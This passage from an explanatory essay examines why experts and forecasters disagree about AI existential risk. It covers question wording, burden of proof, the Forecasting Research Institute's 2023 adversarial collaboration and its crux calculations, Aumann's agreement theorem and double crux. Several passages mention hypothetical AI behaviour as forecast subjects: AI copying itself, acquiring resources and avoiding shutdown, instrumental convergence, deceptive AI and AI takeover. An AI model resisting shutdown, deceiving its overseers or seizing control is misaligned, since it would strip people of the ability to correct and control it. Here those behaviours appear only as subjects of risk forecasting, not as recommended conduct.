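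The institute's date also assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, and the median expert gave that only an 80% chance. These experts' answers therefore imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (half of 80%), and they would put even odds on a later date. Different people answered the Metaculus questions, so definitions and conditions don't explain the whole range from 2028 to 2050. The four-year gap between the two Metaculus dates is better evidence of how much a definition can change a forecast, because both dates come from users of the same site.

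A question can also leave out how likely an event has to be to count. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives an example in *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*. You know that one side of a die has a star and that three other sides might have one. 1/6 is a reasonable answer if someone asks how confident you are that a star will come up, and 4/6 is reasonable if they ask whether one could. CSET suggests reporting both kinds of number when the uncertainty comes mainly from ignorance, as it does with AI.

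The Munk Debate in Toronto in June 2023 had a motion of the second kind, that AI research and development "poses an existential threat". The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark spoke for it, and the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell spoke against it. About two-thirds of the audience supported the motion beforehand and slightly fewer did afterwards. The opponents won because the organisers judge a debate by which side gains support. The motion didn't specify how likely the threat was, or by when. A listener who put the risk at 1% could reasonably have voted either way, depending on whether they considered 1% alarming or small, so we can infer little from the vote about what the audience expected to happen.

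### Who has to overturn the default

In debates about AI, people often treat their opponents' failure to prove a claim as evidence that it is false. This is a mistake, like concluding from an acquittal that the defendant is probably innocent. Jurors who think he is 70% likely to be guilty should still acquit him, because the prosecution has to prove its case.

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) describes a project that brought sceptics together with people worried about AI. One sceptic complained of a "lack of convincing argument" for being highly certain that a superintelligence would decide to eliminate people. Another sceptic, whom the organisers had asked for the worried side's best points, wrote that the sceptics had offered "no convincing argument" for dismissing instrumental convergence, the idea that almost any goal would give an AI a reason to acquire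 resources and avoid being switched off. Each complaint assumes that the other side should lose if the evidence is inconclusive.

One reader of the results defended the sceptics' default. The reader thought sceptics needed less of an argument about specific scenarios because nobody has ever built AGI, supply chains that could run without people, or a cheap and easily copied technology that kills millions. The lack of precedent is a reason to start from a low probability, but it doesn't establish how low, as Freitas-Groff's calculations with harmless inventions showed. The worried participants also started from a different precedent, the many large mammals that died out after people arrived.

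A burden of proof is useful when someone has to act and needs a rule for unclear cases. Narayanan and Kapoor use one this way when they ask supporters of restrictions to justify them. A forecaster choosing between probabilities of 0.1% and 20% can't use such a rule. She and her opponent each need a starting estimate and a reason for it.

### Defending a conclusion or questioning an argument

In his 2021 discussions with Richard Ngo, Yudkowsky defended the conclusion that any AI powerful enough to save the world would very probably be dangerous. Ngo often asked instead whether Yudkowsky's abstractions could justify so much confidence, and what they had successfully predicted in advance. Yudkowsky compared the situation to hearing about a new perpetual motion machine, which a physicist can reject without finding the faulty part because it would break a known law. Ngo doubted that Yudkowsky's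 ideas about intelligence had earned the same trust as the laws of physics.

A mathematician can reject a proof and still believe the theorem. Similarly, Ngo questioned Yudkowsky's theory, but he worked on AI safety and took the danger seriously, so anyone who heard his questions as a case for optimism misunderstood him. Yudkowsky could not have answered those questions by describing more ways for AI to go wrong. Their exchange can help readers decide how far to rely on Yudkowsky's theory, but they would have to ask Ngo directly how large he thought the risk was.

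### Twenty-two people look for the source of their disagreement

After the 2022 forecasting tournament, some readers suspected that the two sides still disagreed because they hadn't talked enough or hadn't understood each other. The Forecasting Research Institute therefore organised an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out what would change their minds. It ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023.

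The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, had recommended many of them. The organisers wanted the groups to disagree, so the gap between them doesn't show how far apart typical experts and forecasters are.

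The participants argued on an online forum, and every two weeks each had a video call with someone from the other group. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31 hours. They all kept returning to the question of whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Rosenberg and colleagues defined such a catastrophe as extinction, or a collapse that kept world output below $1 trillion a year or the population below one million for at least a million years.

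| Chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |

Even this small movement had little to do with the discussion. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them cited the public and political response to AI. GPT-4 had just come out, and governments had begun to talk about regulation. Another of the six moved some probability from catastrophe to an AI takeover. Under this definition, a takeover that leaves a million people alive and the economy running is not an existential catastrophe, although Carlsmith would have counted a permanent loss of human power as one.

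Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap, because when each side listed the best arguments for both positions at the end, the lists were similar. But sceptics were much more likely than concerned participants to say that one good reason for worry was the need to be very careful about extreme dangers, even unlikely ones. That argument supports caution whatever the probability, whereas the concerned participants were mostly trying to show that the probability was high.

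### How they measured the value of a question

A crux is a question whose answer would change a person's mind about the main dispute. The participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, nearly all of which would have an answer by 2030. Participants gave quick forecasts on 33 of them and spent about an hour on each of four others. For each one, they estimated how likely the event was and how likely catastrophe would be if it happened. The organisers then calculated each participant's probability of catastrophe if the event did not happen.

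A good crux must be able to change someone's mind and have a reasonable chance of doing so. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate this with Alice, who puts the risk of catastrophe at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will show it can copy itself and avoid shutdown. If it does, her estimate will rise to 28%, and if it doesn't, it will fall to 15.7%. These figures are consistent, because 0.35 × 28% + 0.65 × 15.7% is about 20%.

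The value of the question to her is the average improvement she can expect in her logarithmic score from learning the answer. If p is her present probability and q her new one, the expected improvement is

D(q, p) = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

Weighting the two possible answers by their chances gives

0.35 × D(0.28, 0.20) + 0.65 × D(0.157, 0.20) ≈ 0.0045,

using logarithms to base 10. If she could instead learn from a perfect oracle whether the catastrophe will happen, the value would be 0.217. The crux is therefore worth about 2% of perfect knowledge, and by the standards of the project that made it a good question.

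The table shows the median answers for some of the 2030 questions. The medians in one row can come from different people, so they don't always fit together as Alice's figures do.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance | Concerned: risk if it happens | Sceptics: chance | Sceptics: risk if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 25% | 1% | 1% |
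| At least three of five named AI safety researchers halve their own estimates | 20% | 6% | 3% | 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster gives extinction from AI at least a 5% chance | 30% | 28% | 5% | 1% |
| Two major powers are at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 40% | 2% | 0.2% |
| US growth averages at least 4% a year from 2023 | 25% | 25% | 10% | 0.1% |

The most valuable question for each group was whether people like them would change their minds. If the safety researchers became much less worried, the median concerned participant would too, but the median sceptic's view wouldn't change at all. Questions about economic growth, which people often discuss as a sign of dangerous AI, had no value to the median person in either group.

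Rosenberg and colleagues also compared every sceptic with every concerned participant to find cruxes that would bring them closer together. The best crux was whether evaluators would find the three abilities in the table's first row. For this question, they highlight a sceptic and a concerned participant, under the aliases Blake and Yael.

| | Blake | Yael | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
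| If evaluators find the abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| If they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

Blake gave the finding a 15% chance and Yael 31.5%, which the method combines into 22%. With that weighting, the expected gap after 2030 is 21.7 points, one point less than now. The report gives a narrowing of 1.2 points, apparently because it took a 5.35% reduction calculated on its logarithmic scale and applied it to the gap in percentage points. Either way, about 95% of the disagreement would remain.

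If they move closer, it will probably be because nothing happens and Yael becomes less worried. A positive finding would push them further apart, because it would alarm her much more than him. Yael can't expect to move towards Blake using her own probabilities, since her expected estimate is the 22.9% she started with (0.315 × 30.5% + 0.685 × 19.4%). The expected narrowing comes from giving some weight to Blake's view that a positive finding is unlikely.

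Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk (FRI)* gives a general reason why no single question did much better. If two people knew of a question that would probably remove most of their disagreement, they would already disagree less. Similarly, a sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance that their estimate will ever rise above 1%. The organisers also didn't ask what people would believe if several surprising things happened together, which might change their minds much more than any one of them would.

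Some pairs had better cruxes than the groups did. For the sceptic known as Flint and the concerned participant known as Riley, learning the answer to the same question about evaluators would, in expectation, remove 23% of their disagreement.

### What still separated them

Both groups expected powerful AI this century. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant 88%, that by 2100 AI would surpass people's cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. But the concerned group's median estimate of when AI would replace humans as the main force deciding the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

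The sceptics expected such a long wait because they thought that the remaining few per cent of tasks might matter a great deal, that robots would improve more slowly than software, and that people might decide not to use powerful AI widely. They also doubted that an AI would have a reason to kill everyone, or would find it easy to do so.

Changing the question reduced the disagreement far more than discussion did. In the last two rows of this table, the bad outcomes include extinction, the loss of half the population, and a fall in average human wellbeing below 4 out of 10.

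| Median probability | Concerned | Sceptics | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 20% | 0.12% | 167 |
| AI kills over 60% of people within five years, by 2100 | 32% | 1% | 32 |
| At least one of several bad outcomes from AI by 2100 | 35% | 7.6% | 4.6 |
| At least one of the same outcomes by 3023 | 40% | 30% | 1.3 |

80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) describes the sceptics' view of the next thousand years as one of the project's thought-provoking conclusions. This view doesn't mean the sceptics agree that AI will probably destroy us, because the outcomes it covers are much wider than extinction and include harm that people do with AI on purpose. The sceptics also put most of their probability after 2100, when there would have been more time to prepare.

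The groups could also agree on an event and disagree about what it would mean. Across both groups, ten people thought that world economic growth above 15% in some year before 2070 would indicate higher risk. Eight thought it would indicate lower risk, because it would suggest that people had learned to control very capable AI. Four thought it made no difference.

Rosenberg and colleagues attribute much of the remaining disagreement to general outlook. Sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps, which the concerned group was more willing to use. One reader thought this distrust was sensible, and added that people who work on AI safety have more to lose by changing their minds. Their work would matter less if the risk were small, while a superforecaster could raise an estimate from 0.1% to 2% with little to lose. The reader may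 be right, but this is a guess about motives that the project didn't test.

### Doubts about the project's own definitions

Some participants and readers thought the project suffered from the problem it was studying. One question was whether researchers would publish several examples of AI models pursuing the subgoals that instrumental convergence predicts. A participant said the forecast was "essentially meaningless" because it depended so heavily on who judged the examples. Rosenberg and colleagues accept that poor wording may have made some important subjects look irrelevant.

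A reader of the institute's summary thought extremely bad outcomes were about five times as likely as extinction, and that the focus on extinction might be misleading. The reader also could not tell what it meant for AI to "displace" humans, since the term could cover people who follow honest advice from AI, gradually turn themselves into machines, or carefully choose AI successors. Hanson might welcome some of these futures, so agreeing on a date for displacement would not settle whether anything had gone wrong.

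The question about evaluators was the project's best, but it has a similar weakness. A reader commenting on another copy of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary argued that one version of the question's criteria was much harder to meet than the rest, because the largest models need specialised hardware that a team of engineers would have to set up. One of the sceptics pointed out that a model might meet the criteria "only barely". Blake and Yael could therefore have had different achievements in mind when they gave 15% and 31.5%. An incident like the Hugging Face break-in would not settle the question by itself, since evaluators have to conclude that a model has all three abilities.

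### When rational people have to agree

In 1976, the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that, under certain conditions, two rational people can't knowingly disagree. According to *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, they must start with the same prior probabilities, and their current probabilities and their rationality must be common knowledge. This means that each person knows these things, knows that the other knows them, and so on.

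Suppose the balls in a jar are either two-thirds red and one-third blue or the reverse, and Ann and Bob both start out thinking there is a 50% chance that the jar is mostly red. Each secretly draws a ball and puts it back. Ann's is red, so she raises her estimate to 67%, while Bob's is blue, so he lowers his to 33%. When they announce these numbers, each can work out which color the other drew without being told. One red ball and one blue ball cancel out, so both return to 50%.

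Now suppose Ann started at 80% and Bob at 20%. After they share everything, the two balls still cancel out, so they go back to 80% and 20%. Neither has made a mistake in reasoning, and further discussion of the same evidence won't help.

The participants in the collaboration were closer to this second case. They knew one another's forecasts, but one group began from slow historical change and the other from what happened to less intelligent species. They also didn't trust each other's judgment enough to treat an opponent's forecast as evidence. The median sceptic, for example, was indifferent to the views of safety researchers. *The Unilateralist's Curse* calls the assumption of identical priors problematic and adds that people may find it hard to make their honest estimates common knowledge.

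The theorem therefore doesn't show that either group was irrational, but it does give both a reason to be uneasy about their own estimates. A concerned participant who sees careful people stay at 0.12% after 80 hours should ask what they know that she doesn't, and a sceptic should ask the same about the people at 20%. If the other group knows nothing extra, each has to explain why their own starting point is better.

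### What might help

The easiest remedy is to agree on definitions before giving numbers. The project's results are the best evidence for this, since the ratio between the groups' estimates fell from 167 to 4.6 when the organisers asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over the same period. With a shared definition, people will know how much they really disagree about the future, though the definition won't make them agree.

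Double crux, a technique that the Center for Applied Rationality has taught in its workshops, starts with a claim that two people disagree about. Each looks for a second claim that would change their mind about the first. If they find one that would do this for both of them, and they disagree about it, they discuss that claim instead, and repeat the process until they reach something they can check. Suppose one person wants to pause AI development and another doesn't, but both would switch sides if they changed their minds about whether developers can reliably detect a deceptive AI. They can then stop arguing about pauses and look at the research on detection.

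The adversarial collaboration was a large attempt at something similar, using probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers. Its results suggest that a clean double crux about extinction is rare, and that two individuals are more likely than two camps to find one.

Evidence from other fields is a little more encouraging. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had worked with their opponents whether anyone's beliefs had shifted. About 34% said yes, 24% said no, and 41% said it was complicated. Some in the last group said they had learned when each side's theory holds. These are self-reports, and the scholars had often run studies together to test their theories, which people who disagree about the year 2100 can't do for the main question.

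People who bet also have to agree on the wording of a question, and the bet leaves a record of who was right. But a suitable question can be hard to find, as Christiano and Yudkowsky discovered before they bet on the mathematical olympiad.

Debaters can also write down what both sides already believe. In 2025, the *AI as Normal Technology* team and some of the *AI 2027* team published a joint statement in the magazine Asterisk. They agreed that AI will behave like a normal technology until "strong AGI" exists, and that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if companies built and deployed it in the near future. They also agreed that nobody has solved AI alignment, that AI should not control critical systems, and that governments should be able to notice if a company secretly starts an intelligence explosion.

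No one had to give up a forecast to sign this, so it isn't evidence that the two sides had persuaded each other. But it corrects a common misreading of each side. Narayanan and Kapoor do not claim that every possible AI would be normal, and *AI 2027* does not claim that present systems are already beyond control. The two sides still disagree mainly about how soon strong AGI could arrive and how quickly it would then change the world.
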